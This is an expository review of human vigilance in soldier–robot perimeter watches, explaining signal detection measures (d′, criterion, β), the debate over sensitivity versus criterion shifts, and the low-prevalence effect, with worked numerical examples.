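# Human vigilance when a person watches a perimeter with a robot teammate: missed targets, false alarms and the limits of oversight

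## The watch: a person, a perimeter and a robot

Vigilance, or sustained attention, is the ability to keep looking or listening for something that seldom happens and to notice it when it does. Sentries, air traffic controllers, factory inspectors and nuclear power plant operators depend on it. Psychologists have studied it systematically since the Second World War, when Norman Mackworth began experiments for the Royal Air Force on why trained radar observers overlooked German submarines. A newer case is a guard who works with an autonomous robot. The robot does its part of a mission without anyone steering it, and the guard watches the surroundings for threats while reading the robot's messages and sometimes answering them. How well people detect threats under these conditions is of practical importance to armies. It also matters for autonomous systems more generally, because a common safeguard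 is to have a person notice when the machine goes wrong.

Most of the direct evidence comes from a few simulator studies by the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida. The researchers based their scenario on the cordon and search, an infantry operation.

### Cordon and search

In a cordon and search, soldiers seal off an area and search the buildings inside it for people, weapons or other evidence. American forces used cordon and search constantly in Iraq and Afghanistan, including to capture Saddam Hussein in December 2003. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Air Land Sea Bulletin* (2010), a US inter-service periodical on tactics, describes the usual organisation: a command element, a search element, a reserve, and a security element that forms two rings. The outer cordon keeps anyone from moving into the area, including enemy reinforcements and civilians who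 might disrupt the search. It can stretch over many blocks, with traffic control points, observation posts and patrols. The inner cordon protects the searchers and stops people from entering or leaving the search area, which may be a single building or part of one. Its members often work from overwatch positions, which have a clear view of the ground around the searchers.

The number of people who cross that view depends partly on tactics. The searchers may gather the inhabitants at a central point or confine them to their homes, and confinement presumably leaves a street much emptier than it is on a market day. Missed targets and false alarms are both dangerous. An armed man whom the cordon overlooks can reach the searchers from behind, and the same issue of the bulletin carries an article on civilian casualties that resulted from miscommunication over the identification of targets.

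*Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance (RCTA)* (Abich, Barber and colleagues, 2017) reports on a December 2015 meeting where roboticists and psychologists used this operation to think about soldier–robot teams. They considered robots for every element except command, because the other roles are the most dangerous for soldiers. They also observed that robots do monotonous work without tiring and so might suit long surveillance, taking over the watch itself. But robots at the time had short sensor range, struggled with shiny objects and difficult lighting, and were poor at classifying the things that people consider important. In the experiments closest to the scenario, the robot is instead indoors and the person is on the cordon.

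Barber, Abich and colleagues (2018), in *Soldier–Robot Team Communication*, give two reasons against having soldiers on foot steer a robot. Continuous live video from the robot taxes the operator's vision and thinking. It also keeps the operator "heads down" over a screen most of the time, and a soldier looking at a screen cannot guard a street. In principle, an autonomous robot frees the soldier to watch the surroundings. It still has to tell its human partner what it is doing, though, and it may need help when it cannot choose between two routes or two buildings. These reports and requests replace the video feed, but they also require attention.

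### What reaches the watcher, and what the watcher does

The simulation closest to a real inner cordon comes from a doctoral experiment, *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming* (Lakhmani, 2019). A simulated robot searched a building for high-value targets while the participant sat before two monitors. One showed the outside of the building and its surroundings as a soldier posted there would see them. The other showed the robot's interface, with a map, the robot's camera view, messages from command, and icons for the robot's current goal, its reason for that goal and the outcome it predicted. In some conditions, a question from the robot about the participant's own reasoning periodically replaced part of this interface, while people and vehicles kept appearing on the first monitor.

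The participant repeatedly searched the scene, decided what each new person or vehicle was, reported it by clicking a button, glanced at the robot's display, and answered the robot's questions. There were separate buttons for a person, a dangerous person, a vehicle, a dangerous vehicle, an obstacle that blocked the view, and an intruder approaching the building. The intruder button involved some teamwork, since the participant used it to warn the robot of people near the entrance and the robot chased away those who got in.

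Barber and colleagues studied a task closer to a patrol than to guarding a post. Soldiers from Fort Benning moved along a fixed route through a simulated city while the robot travelled a separate route and never came into view. They had to click on enemy soldiers and armed civilians and ignore friendly soldiers and unarmed civilians. The task included harmless people whom the watcher should not report, which most of the theory of detection requires.

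### A guard post, and the terms for describing it

In an invented example, a guard stands on a roof opposite a house that a robot is searching. In one hour, 120 people walk past, and six of them carry a weapon under a coat or in a bag. The guard must report everyone who is armed and nobody else.

Each passer-by is an *event*, meaning anything that appears and that the guard must judge. The six armed people are *targets*, events that the guard must report. The other 114 are *distractors*, events that resemble a target but call for no report. A man carrying a long umbrella is a better distractor than a small child. The *event rate*, the number of events per minute, is two here. The *target probability*, the share of events that are targets, is six in 120, or 5%. Vigilance researchers often call a target a "signal", and some call target probability "signal probability" or "prevalence".

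Every event ends in one of four outcomes. Suppose the hour goes like this:

| | Guard reports | Guard does not report |
|---|---|---|
| **Armed (6 targets)** | 5 hits | 1 miss |
| **Unarmed (114 distractors)** | 3 false alarms | 111 correct rejections |

The guard has caught five of six targets, about 83%, and has wrongly reported fewer than 3% of the distractors. Even so, three of the eight reports, more than a third, concern harmless people, because harmless people far outnumbered targets.

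A guard may miss a weapon because they can't tell it from an umbrella, or because they think it looks suspicious but want more evidence before raising the alarm. The guard's *sensitivity* is their ability to tell targets from distractors, and their *criterion* is the amount of evidence they want before reporting. Researchers use signal detection theory to estimate the two separately, as d′ and c, from hit and false alarm rates.

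By these definitions, the laboratory watches differ greatly from the guard's watch on the roof. Barber and colleagues presented 15, 30 or 60 events a minute with a target probability of 13.33%, or two, four or eight threats a minute. At the middle rate, a threat appeared every 15 seconds on average, compared with one every ten minutes for the guard. Lakhmani's scenarios were slower, with 28 events in about six minutes, but every event had its own button and called for a response. The scores were correct identifications, incorrect identifications (a click on the wrong button) and misses (no click within six seconds). Because every event called for a response, there are no correct rejections, and an incorrect identification is not a false alarm in the ordinary sense. Labelling a harmless person dangerous would come close to a false alarm, but the published count combines that error with all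 other clicks on the wrong button.

A *vigilance decrement* occurs when a person detects fewer targets or responds more slowly as a watch goes on. A guard who catches every target at first but misses one in six by the end shows a decrement, while a guard who misses one in six throughout performs poorly but shows none.

*Workload* is how much the task demands of the person. Both research teams measured it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The score is the average of the six ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100. It reflects how demanding the work felt, which may not rise or fall with the number of threats the person missed.

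*Situation awareness* means knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The guard on the roof sees a van stop, understands that it now hides the side door of the house, and expects that someone could approach unseen. Researchers typically measure situation awareness by freezing the simulation and questioning the participant. Lakhmani blanked both screens five times in each scenario and asked ten questions each time. A person can answer such questions well and still click too late on an armed man, so question scores and target detection scores do not substitute for each other.

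### Three jobs that look alike

A person "monitoring" at a guard post with a robot teammate could be doing any of three activities. These differ in what counts as an event, how rare the targets are and what happens after a miss.

The job described so far is *watching the scene beside a robot*. The guard looks for people and vehicles outside while the robot works elsewhere, and must divide attention between the scene and the robot's messages. Barber and colleagues and Lakhmani both studied this job. Lakhmani's participants also followed the robot's progress and answered questions about it, but their detection scores came only from the outdoor scene. Neither experiment scored whether participants noticed the robot's mistakes.

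When the guard's job is *watching the robot itself*, the events to monitor are the robot's actions. If the robot marks forty rooms as clear and one of them is not, that wrong marking is the target. The guard will find it only by looking at the camera feed or the map at the right moment and recognising that something is wrong. The evidence for this job comes mainly from older research on pilots, plant operators and others who supervise automatic equipment. The National Research Council chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, written with tank crews in mind, describes how automation changed the operator's role from active control to supervision, and notes that the familiar problems of vigilance return when an automatic system malfunctions. A characteristic failure is *complacency*, which means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. Applying results about spotting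 gunmen in a street to spotting a robot's errors is a fairly long inference, because a robot's error may look just like its normal behaviour, whereas a gunman is recognisable by sight.

*Checking the robot's detections* becomes part of the guard's job when the robot, or a sensor attached to it, looks for the same threats as the guard. Suppose a detector flags ten of the 120 passers-by. Five of those ten are armed, as is one of the 110 people it did not flag. Each flag prompts the guard to check someone who has a 50% chance of being armed. To find the remaining armed person, the guard must search, without a prompt, a crowd in which fewer than 1% are targets and which the detector has in effect cleared. Researchers have studied this job in experiments with imperfect detection aids, some prone to false alarms and others to misses. The results have little bearing on work with a robot that only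 sends status reports from inside a building.

### In the loop and on the loop

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not by how advanced the technology is. With a *human in the loop*, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a *human on the loop*, operators can monitor and halt the weapon's engagements. With the human *out of the loop*, the weapon, once active, selects and engages targets without further intervention. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so a robot that only searches rooms falls outside it. In wider use, the terms apply to any consequential action. A person in the loop must approve the action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches and can intervene.

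Both arrangements need the person to notice something, but inattention causes harm differently in each. Suppose the robot is about to force a door and a family is hiding behind it. If the guard is in the loop, the robot waits for approval, and a guard who is looking elsewhere causes a delay. The harm comes when the guard looks at the picture, fails to see the family and approves. If the guard is on the loop, the robot goes ahead unless someone objects, so a guard who looks away for a few seconds can miss the chance to stop it. In the terms used for the guard post, the wrong action is the target, and a miss is either a mistaken approval or a failure to object. A guard in the loop knows when to look because the robot requests approval. A guard on the loop gets no such cue and has to keep watching for an error that may come at any moment or not at all, which is a vigilance task in the full sense.

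US policy does not specify how much a person on watch must notice. Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. Much of that involvement can take place before anyone switches the weapon on. The directive also requires adequate training and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. These help operators interpret what they are already looking at, but a clear display of the robot's camera feed does not help a guard who is watching the street.

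## How detection is scored: sensitivity and criterion

A hit rate alone is a poor measure of how well a person is watching, because a guard who reported every passer-by would catch every armed one. Signal detection theory therefore also uses the false-alarm rate. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in their history of the field, *The vigilance decrement*, date the theory's use in vigilance research to the early 1960s. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, another review, finds that researchers still rely heavily on hit rates, accuracy and reaction times.

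### Two curves and a cut-off

The theory assumes that each event gives the watcher some amount of evidence that it is a target, measured on a single scale from low to high. For the guard on the roof, the evidence might be how a coat hangs or how someone carries a bag. The evidence varies from person to person because some armed people hide their weapons well, some unarmed people carry umbrellas, and the guard's own eyes and brain add random error. A plot of how often each level of evidence occurs has two bell-shaped curves, one for distractors and another, further to the right, for targets. Where the curves overlap, the same evidence could come from an armed or an unarmed person.

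In the theory, the guard decides whether to report by setting a cut-off on the scale and reporting everything above it. Gawron (2019) explains in *The Watching* that the cut-off divides the two curves into four areas, one for each outcome. The part of the target curve above the cut-off gives the hits, and the part below gives the misses. The part of the distractor curve above the cut-off gives the false alarms, and the part below gives the correct rejections. The best cut-off depends on how rare targets are and how serious each kind of error is.

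According to Klein and Feltmate, a participant at a 1961 symposium reported that watchers made more hits and fewer false alarms after practice, and supposed that signal detection theory would call this a stricter criterion. The psychologist Donald Broadbent disagreed and drew the theory's two curves, one for noise alone and one for signal plus noise. A stricter criterion lowers both hits and false alarms, so hits can rise while false alarms fall only if the curves move farther apart.

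### Calculating d′ and c

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Nobody can observe the curves, but the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (FA) show where the cut-off falls on each of them. The function z converts these rates to standard deviations. For a proportion p, z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has p of the area to its left, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. Most spreadsheets calculate it with NORM.S.INV.

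Suppose a watcher reports 5% of distractors and 90% of targets. Only 5% of the distractor curve lies above the cut-off, so the cut-off is 1.64 standard deviations above the centre of that curve, which is −z(FA). Since 90% of the target curve lies above it, the cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations below the centre of the target curve, which is z(H). Adding the two distances gives the separation of the curves:

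d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves:

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

A c of zero means the watcher favours neither answer. The watcher is reluctant to report a target when c is positive and inclined to report one when c is negative. When d′ is zero, the watcher reports targets no more often than distractors. With c at zero, a d′ of 1 corresponds to a hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 31%, and a d′ of 3 corresponds to rates of 93% and 7%. The guard on the roof, who caught five of six armed people and wrongly reported three of 114 others, had a d′ of about 2.9 and a c of about 0.5.

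The table applies the formulas to three invented watchers.

| Watcher | Hits | False alarms | z(H) | z(FA) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1% | 0.84 | −2.33 | 3.17 | 0.74 |
| B | 80% | 10% | 0.84 | −1.28 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| C, start of watch | 90% | 5% | 1.28 | −1.64 | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| C, end of watch | 75% | 1.2% | 0.67 | −2.26 | 2.93 | 0.79 |

A and B catch the same share of targets, but A is much better at telling targets from distractors. On a street with 114 unarmed passers-by an hour, A would wrongly report about one of them and B about eleven. B could match A's false-alarm rate by using a stricter criterion, but B's hit rate would then drop to about 42%.

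C misses 10% of targets at the start and 25% at the end, but false alarms have also fallen by about three-quarters and d′ has not changed. C therefore still tells armed from unarmed people equally well, but now requires more evidence before reporting. Someone looking only at hits would wrongly conclude that C had got worse at spotting weapons. According to the theory, C could recover the lost hits by reporting doubtful cases again, which would return false alarms to their earlier rate. An observer whose d′ had fallen could recover them only by making more false alarms than before.

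### When the watcher raises no false alarms

Careful watchers often raise no false alarms, and the formula then fails because z(0) is minus infinity. Researchers usually adjust the counts to avoid this. The log-linear correction adds 0.5 each to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 each to the number of targets and the number of distractors.

If a watcher catches 16 of 20 targets and reports none of 130 distractors, the corrected hit rate is 16.5/21, the corrected false-alarm rate is 0.5/131, and d′ is 3.46. With the same hits but no reports on 1,000 distractors, the corrected false-alarm rate is 0.5/1,001 and d′ is 4.08. The two scores differ by about 0.6 although neither record contains a false alarm. A different correction, which treats a false-alarm rate of zero as 1% and leaves the hit rate alone, gives 3.17 for both records. Differences of this size make it risky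 to compare d′ between a short block and a long one, or between studies that handle zeros differently.

Rare targets cause a similar problem for the hit rate. If the guard on the roof had missed one more of the six armed people, d′ would have dropped from 2.9 to 2.4. The hit rate would also have needed a correction if the guard had caught all six.

### Can a stricter criterion look like lost sensitivity?

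Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in *A Critical Examination of the Evidence for Sensitivity Loss in Modern Vigilance Tasks* (2016) that near-zero false-alarm rates have led vigilance researchers to mistake a stricter criterion for a loss of sensitivity. When a watcher becomes stricter, hits and false alarms should fall together. If false alarms are already at zero, only hits can fall, and calculated sensitivity falls with them.

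An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. A watcher has a true d′ of 4 throughout a watch and judges 20 targets and 130 distractors in each half. Only the cut-off changes, becoming stricter in the second half, and hits fall from 18 to 15. With a d′ of 4 and 90% hits, the true false-alarm rate is about 0.3%, so the first half will most likely have no false alarms, and the second half is even more likely to have none. If neither half has any, the d′ calculated with the log-linear correction falls from 3.85 to 3.31, even though the watcher's true sensitivity has not changed.

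The problem is worse with A′, the other index of sensitivity in common use, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination:

A′ = ½ + (H − FA)(1 + H − FA) / [4H(1 − FA)]

With no false alarms, A′ reduces to ¾ + H/4, which is just the hit rate rescaled. Klein and Feltmate describe simulations by McCarley, Yamani and Gyles in which A′ fell as the criterion moved away from neutral in either direction, even though true sensitivity stayed the same. A measure with the log-linear correction was much more robust to low false-alarm rates. The correction still cannot add information missing from the record, as the example of the watcher with 130 distractors shows.

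Thomson and colleagues tested their argument online. Participants saw one word at a time and responded only to four-legged animals, such as "cougar" or "llama". In the standard version, each block of 100 words contained ten targets and 90 neutral words, such as "apple". In the other version, ten lures replaced ten of the neutral words. The lures were animals without four legs, such as "canary" or "lobster", chosen to attract false alarms. When the researchers counted all non-targets together, sensitivity fell and the criterion became stricter in both versions. When they compared targets with lures alone, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity did not fall. They concluded that much of the sensitivity loss reported in the literature might be a shift in criterion.

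Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) replied in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*. Their main technical objection is that lures add a third curve between those for neutral words and targets. A participant may then use two cut-offs, one to tell neutral words from lures and another to tell lures from targets, and there are three distances between curves instead of one. Analysing lures alone also leaves out 80 neutral words per block, even though reading them may have used up attention the participant needed to tell lures from targets. The researchers also criticise the setting, a 12-minute task that people did online wherever they liked, and the use of word meanings when most vigilance research uses sights and sounds.

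Fraulini and colleagues accept that low false-alarm rates limit signal detection measures, but add that they distort measures of criterion too, so this limitation cannot by itself show that the criterion was responsible. In the invented watcher's data, for example, the true c rises by 0.61 between the two halves, but the rise calculated from the corrected counts is only 0.27. Fraulini and colleagues also cite a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies that found substantial losses of sensitivity. This support is weaker than it seems, because pooling studies does not remove a distortion that many of them may share.

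The same five researchers then repeated the word task in a laboratory with 130 students. Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues (2018), in *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?*, report that hits and false alarms both fell over the 12 minutes and that the criterion became stricter. Sensitivity rose by both d′ and A′, and it also rose when they compared targets with lures alone. The critics' own data therefore show no sensitivity loss in this task, and they conflict with the original result, in which A′ fell. The lures also unintentionally reduced the number of targets people caught, so the two versions of the task differed in more than their false alarms.

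A twelve-minute word-reading task cannot establish what happens when a person watches a street for hours. Klein and Feltmate accept that very low false-alarm rates can produce a spurious loss of sensitivity, but they think it is unjustified to reject sensitivity losses in all vigilance tasks.

### Designing a task that produces false alarms

One solution is to use a task in which people make enough false alarms to measure. In 1970, Swets and Kristofferson recommended targets faint enough to keep d′ between 1 and 2 and a false-alarm rate above about 2%. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, propose adapting an existing test, the Continuous Temporal Expectancy Task. Participants watch a stream of images and respond only to the longer ones. About 90% of the images last 800 milliseconds, and the rest last 1,120. The difference is subtle, and detection starts to decline within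 about three minutes, so researchers can observe several declines in one session and pool the errors.

In its existing form, the test also produces few false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht suggest making participants more willing to respond by changing how common the long images are, what the instructions emphasise or how the rewards work. They prefer this to tests in which people respond to nearly everything and hold back for a rare target. Those tests produce plenty of errors, but many reflect trouble stopping a habitual response. *Beyond detection rate* is a proposal and contains no new data.

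The group has since reported two experiments at conferences, with different results. Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025), in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, tested 56 people with targets at 10%, 15% and 20% of images. Over time, the hit rate and d′ fell and c rose, which suggests both a loss of sensitivity and a stricter criterion. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, had participants judge every image as short or long, which separates a judgment of "short" from a failure to respond. Hits and false alarms both fell and c rose again, but d′ did not change reliably. Failures to respond became more common, but not by enough to explain the shift in criterion.

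Requiring people to answer every time is only one possible reason the 2026 experiment found no clear loss of sensitivity. Its images also lasted about twice as long, 1,640 or 2,040 milliseconds, so events came at roughly half the pace, and the long images were only about a quarter longer than the short ones instead of 50% longer. Any of these changes could account for the difference. The 2026 estimate for d′ still suggested a slight decline, so a small loss remains possible. Neither abstract gives the false-alarm rates, so it is unclear how far the new versions solve the problem that prompted them.

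The vigilance researcher Harry Jerison raised an older objection to this approach at a symposium in 1976. He recalled Don Norman's suggestion that experimenters change the task to induce more false alarms. Jerison replied that people on watch make very few, and that forcing the rate up might remove the features that make the task a test of sustained attention. A guard who must judge every passer-by, every second or two, is no longer doing the job the experiment was meant to explain.

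### Lapses, guesses and curves of different widths

The theory assumes that the watcher takes in every event, but a guard who glances at the robot's display for ten seconds takes in nothing from the street during that time. Suppose a watcher achieves 90% hits and 5% false alarms when looking, but looks away for a fifth of the events and reports none of those. The overall rates fall to 72% and 4%, so d′ drops from 2.93 to 2.33 and c rises from 0.18 to 0.58. The watcher appears less sensitive and more cautious, although the only change is that they sometimes look elsewhere. This may be the most relevant weakness of the scores for a person who works beside a robot.

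Gyles, Yamani and McCarley explain in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that detection can decline because observers become less sensitive, adopt a stricter cut-off, lapse more often or become less likely to guess "yes" during a lapse. A record of hits and false alarms contains only two numbers, so it cannot determine all four quantities.

Researchers can learn more by varying signal strength and plotting the proportion of "yes" responses against it, which usually produces an S-shaped curve. The curve's horizontal position reflects the criterion and its steepness reflects sensitivity, while lapses keep it below 100% and guesses keep it above 0%. McCarley and Yamani (2021) used this method in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* and found a stricter criterion, a loss of sensitivity and more lapses among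 99 young adults. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022) applied it to existing data from 553 people in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*. An earlier analysis of those data with A′ had found a highly significant loss of sensitivity, but Klein and Feltmate note that the curves suggested lapses instead. To use the method at a guard post, an experimenter would have to present weapons that range from openly carried to almost completely hidden.

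The formula for d′ also assumes that the two curves are equally wide. Gawron lists this among the assumptions that Broadbent questioned in 1971. It is doubtful on a street, where unarmed passers-by may vary widely, from children to men with long parcels, while the armed people resemble one another. Suppose the distractor curve is one and a half times as wide as the target curve, and a watcher starts with 93.3% hits and 6.7% false alarms. If the watcher tightens the cut-off until false alarms reach 1.2%, hits fall to about 65%, and the calculated d′ drops from 3.0 to 2.6 even though neither curve has moved. If the targets varied more than the distractors, the same change would make d′ rise.

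Researchers can check for unequal widths by asking watchers how confident they are in each answer. Ratings such as "sure", "fairly sure" and "doubtful" act as several cut-offs, each with a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and its shape shows whether the widths differ. Confidence ratings, like the requirement to answer every time, add work that real guards do not have.

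### An open scene has no fixed number of distractors

In the laboratory, the experimenter knows the denominator of the false-alarm rate, which is the number of distractors the computer presented. On a street, the rate has no obvious denominator. In the example of the guard on the roof, it was 114 because each unarmed person who walked past was assumed to count as one event. A real guard might look properly at only 40 of them and ignore the rest as plainly harmless. Or the guard might also examine parked cars, windows and rubbish bags, and look at some people several times, making 1,000 judgements in the hour.

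The guard makes three false alarms in every case, but the score depends on how many distractors the analyst counts. With 40 distractors, the false-alarm rate is 7.5% and d′ is 2.4. With 114, d′ is 2.9. With 1,000, the rate is 0.3% and d′ is 3.7. The criterion also rises, from 0.24 with 40 distractors to 0.89 with 1,000. If the street became busier during the watch and the analyst counted everyone who passed, d′ could rise without any change in the guard.

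Simulators ease this problem because the experimenter controls who appears, but they do not always remove it. Barber and colleagues, for example, could not compute d′ for their soldiers. Without a reliable count of distractors, it is safer to report the share of known targets that the watcher caught and the number of false alarms per hour. These figures cannot separate sensitivity from criterion, but they do not require guessing how many harmless things the watcher considered.

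## How target and distractor rates change hits and false alarms

Suppose the guard on the roof watches a street where two people walk past each minute and one in twenty carries a weapon. A market then opens and doubles the crowd, which raises the event rate to four people a minute. If the extra people are all unarmed, six armed people still pass each hour, but target probability halves from 5% to 2.5%. If one in twenty of the extra people is armed, target probability stays at 5% and twelve armed people pass each hour. The shoppers may also carry long parcels and umbrellas, and so look more like armed people than the earlier passers-by did.

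Target probability, event rate and the resemblance between distractors and targets often change together, on real streets and in experiments, but they affect a watcher differently. Target probability mainly affects the criterion, because it determines how much evidence is worth acting on. Greater resemblance lowers d′ by bringing the two curves closer together. Event rate, which is not part of the basic theory, limits how long the watcher can look at each event, and a shorter look gives poorer evidence or none.

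### The best criterion

Over many events, a watcher does best by reporting whenever the expected gain from a report exceeds the expected loss. If the event is a target, a report earns the value of a hit and avoids the cost of a miss. If it is a distractor, a report forfeits the value of a correct rejection and incurs the cost of a false alarm. The watcher should therefore report when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a target as from a distractor, where

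β = [P(distractor)/P(target)] × [(value of correct rejection + cost of false alarm)/(value of hit + cost of miss)]

The first bracket is the odds against a target before the watcher has looked. The second compares what is at stake with each kind of event. When the two curves are normal and equally wide, evidence at a distance x above their midpoint is e^(d′x) times as likely to come from a target as from a distractor. Setting this equal to β and solving for x gives the best position for the cut-off:

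c = ln β / d′

A watcher with a d′ of 3.34 and a neutral criterion would catch 95% of targets and wrongly report 5% of distractors. If the stakes are equal for targets and distractors, this watcher's best criterion depends only on target probability.

| Target probability | β | Best c | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| 13.33% | 6.5 | 0.56 | 86.6% | 1.3% |
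| 5% | 19 | 0.88 | 78.5% | 0.54% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.38 | 61.6% | 0.12% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2.07 | 34.5% | 0.009% |

At a target rate of 13.33%, the proportion Barber and colleagues used with their soldiers, this ideal watcher catches about 87% of targets. At 0.1%, the same watcher catches only about 35%, even with no lapse of attention, fatigue or loss of sensitivity. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, missing most targets is the right policy at this rate because it leads to fewer errors overall. Among 100,000 passers-by, of whom 100 are armed, the ideal watcher misses about 65 armed people and makes nine false alarms, or about 75 errors in total. A watcher who kept the neutral criterion would miss only five armed people but make more than 4,700 false alarms. Someone who never reported anyone would make 100 errors, all of them misses.

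Few commanders would treat the stakes with a target and with a distractor as equal. If the stakes with a target are 100 times those with a distractor, then at 0.1% targets β falls from 999 to about 10 and the best c from 2.07 to 0.69. The watcher catches 84% of armed people and wrongly reports 0.9% of the others. If two people walk past each minute, the watcher raises a false alarm roughly every 55 minutes, while an armed person passes about every eight hours, so more than nine reports in ten concern someone harmless. If the stakes with a target are 1,000 times those with a distractor, the best c is close to 0. The watcher then catches 95% of armed people but raises nearly six false alarms an hour, and about 98% of reports are wrong.

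The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how bad a miss must be, relative to a false alarm, for a given criterion to be the best one. With 5% targets, the guard on the roof had a d′ of about 2.9 and a c of about 0.5. That criterion is best for someone who thinks a miss is between four and five times as bad as a false alarm. An organisation that finds the guard too cautious may disagree with that ratio, or may never have told the guard what ratio it wanted.

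### Distractors that look like targets

When distractors resemble targets more closely, the distractor curve moves towards the target curve. Suppose this reduces the ideal watcher's d′ from 3.34 to 2 while target probability stays at 13.33%. If the watcher keeps requiring the same amount of evidence, hits stay at 87%, but false alarms rise from 1.3% to 19%. If the watcher adjusts to the new best criterion, false alarms rise only to 2.6%, but hits fall to 53%. Harder distractors therefore reduce hits, increase false alarms or do both, depending on how the watcher responds.

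The measured criterion, c, changes even though the watcher demands the same evidence throughout. It is 0.56 with the easy distractors and −0.11 with the hard ones, because c measures distance from the midpoint between the curves, and the hard distractors move that midpoint. An analyst could wrongly conclude that the watcher had become readier to report.

The lures in the word task described earlier reduced hits, which suggests that participants partly adjusted. In a study of two alternating searches, *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult* (Son, Park and Hyun, 2016), targets appeared on 10%, 50% or 90% of trials in the first search and always on 50% in the second. The first search influenced performance in the second only when both used identical items. A guard who seldom sees an armed pedestrian might become too reluctant to report intruders on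 foot near the entrance, while staying accurate about vehicles.

Resemblance also limits how much a second look can help. *Errors in visual search* reports that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, so another look has a fair chance of finding them. When targets are hard to see, people more often miss the same ones again. The experiments varied contrast rather than resemblance, but a well-hidden weapon probably poses a similar problem.

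### The low-prevalence effect

Psychologists who study visual search have tested target probability most thoroughly, usually under the name "prevalence". In a typical experiment, a person looks at a still picture containing several objects and presses one key if a target is there and another if it is not. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), participants searched for tools in cluttered pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Researchers call this rise in misses the *low-prevalence effect*.

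Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found the same pattern when people searched for tools among toys, fruit, clothing and birds, and also published false-alarm rates. The last three columns below give d′, c and the best c with equal stakes, calculated from their averages for ten people.

| Pictures with a target | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Best c |
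|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.70% | 3.74 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 10% | 81% | 0.22% | 3.73 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| 2% | 69% | 0.06% | 3.73 | 1.37 | 1.04 |

Misses tripled while sensitivity barely changed. Between the top and bottom rows, the criterion moved in the direction the theory recommends, by about three-quarters of the ideal amount. It was stricter than ideal throughout, even though the researchers had told participants that missing a tool was unacceptable. The bottom row needs caution because its false-alarm rate of 0.06% amounts to about six false alarms across all ten people.

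*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports a similar result from a larger experiment. Its 141 participants caught 58% of targets at 50% prevalence and 40% at 10%, while false alarms fell from 2% to 0.4%. These averages give a sensitivity (d′) of 2.3 at 50% prevalence and 2.4 at 10%, while the response criterion (c) rises from 0.9 to 1.5.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons of low target prevalence (1% to 30%) with medium prevalence (about 50%), drawn from 29 publications. The criterion was much stricter at low prevalence, by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), meaning that people were less willing to report a target. The difference in sensitivity (d′) was 0.13 standard deviations, and its confidence interval included zero. The size of the criterion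 shift is less certain than its interval suggests, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when weak results go unpublished. The researchers also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons. Some experiments find lower sensitivity for rare targets, but one of them, *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, describes the loss as extremely small compared with the change in criterion.

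Few of these studies tested target rates below 1%, though many real watches have rates that low. The main evidence at those rates comes from *The ultra-rare-item effect*, in which Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a game searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Illegal items as a group were much more common than any of these rare kinds. A guard could therefore be good at spotting common weapons and still miss a type that almost never appears.

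### When nobody says whether the answer was right

In many search experiments, the computer tells participants after each picture whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift was about one standard deviation larger with this feedback than without it. When targets are rare, participants learn after nearly every picture that it contained no target, which may teach them to expect none.

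When people get no feedback, rarer targets can lead to more false alarms instead of more misses. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, asked people to look for a T among Ls, with targets in 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 participants who received feedback missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer, and they answered "absent" sooner. The 98 who received none showed no reliable change in misses, but they made more false alarms when targets were rarer. Psychologists use the term *prevalence-induced concept change* when people widen a category as examples of it become rarer. Cox suggests that people who seldom find a target, and do not know that targets are rare, begin to suspect that they are missing some.

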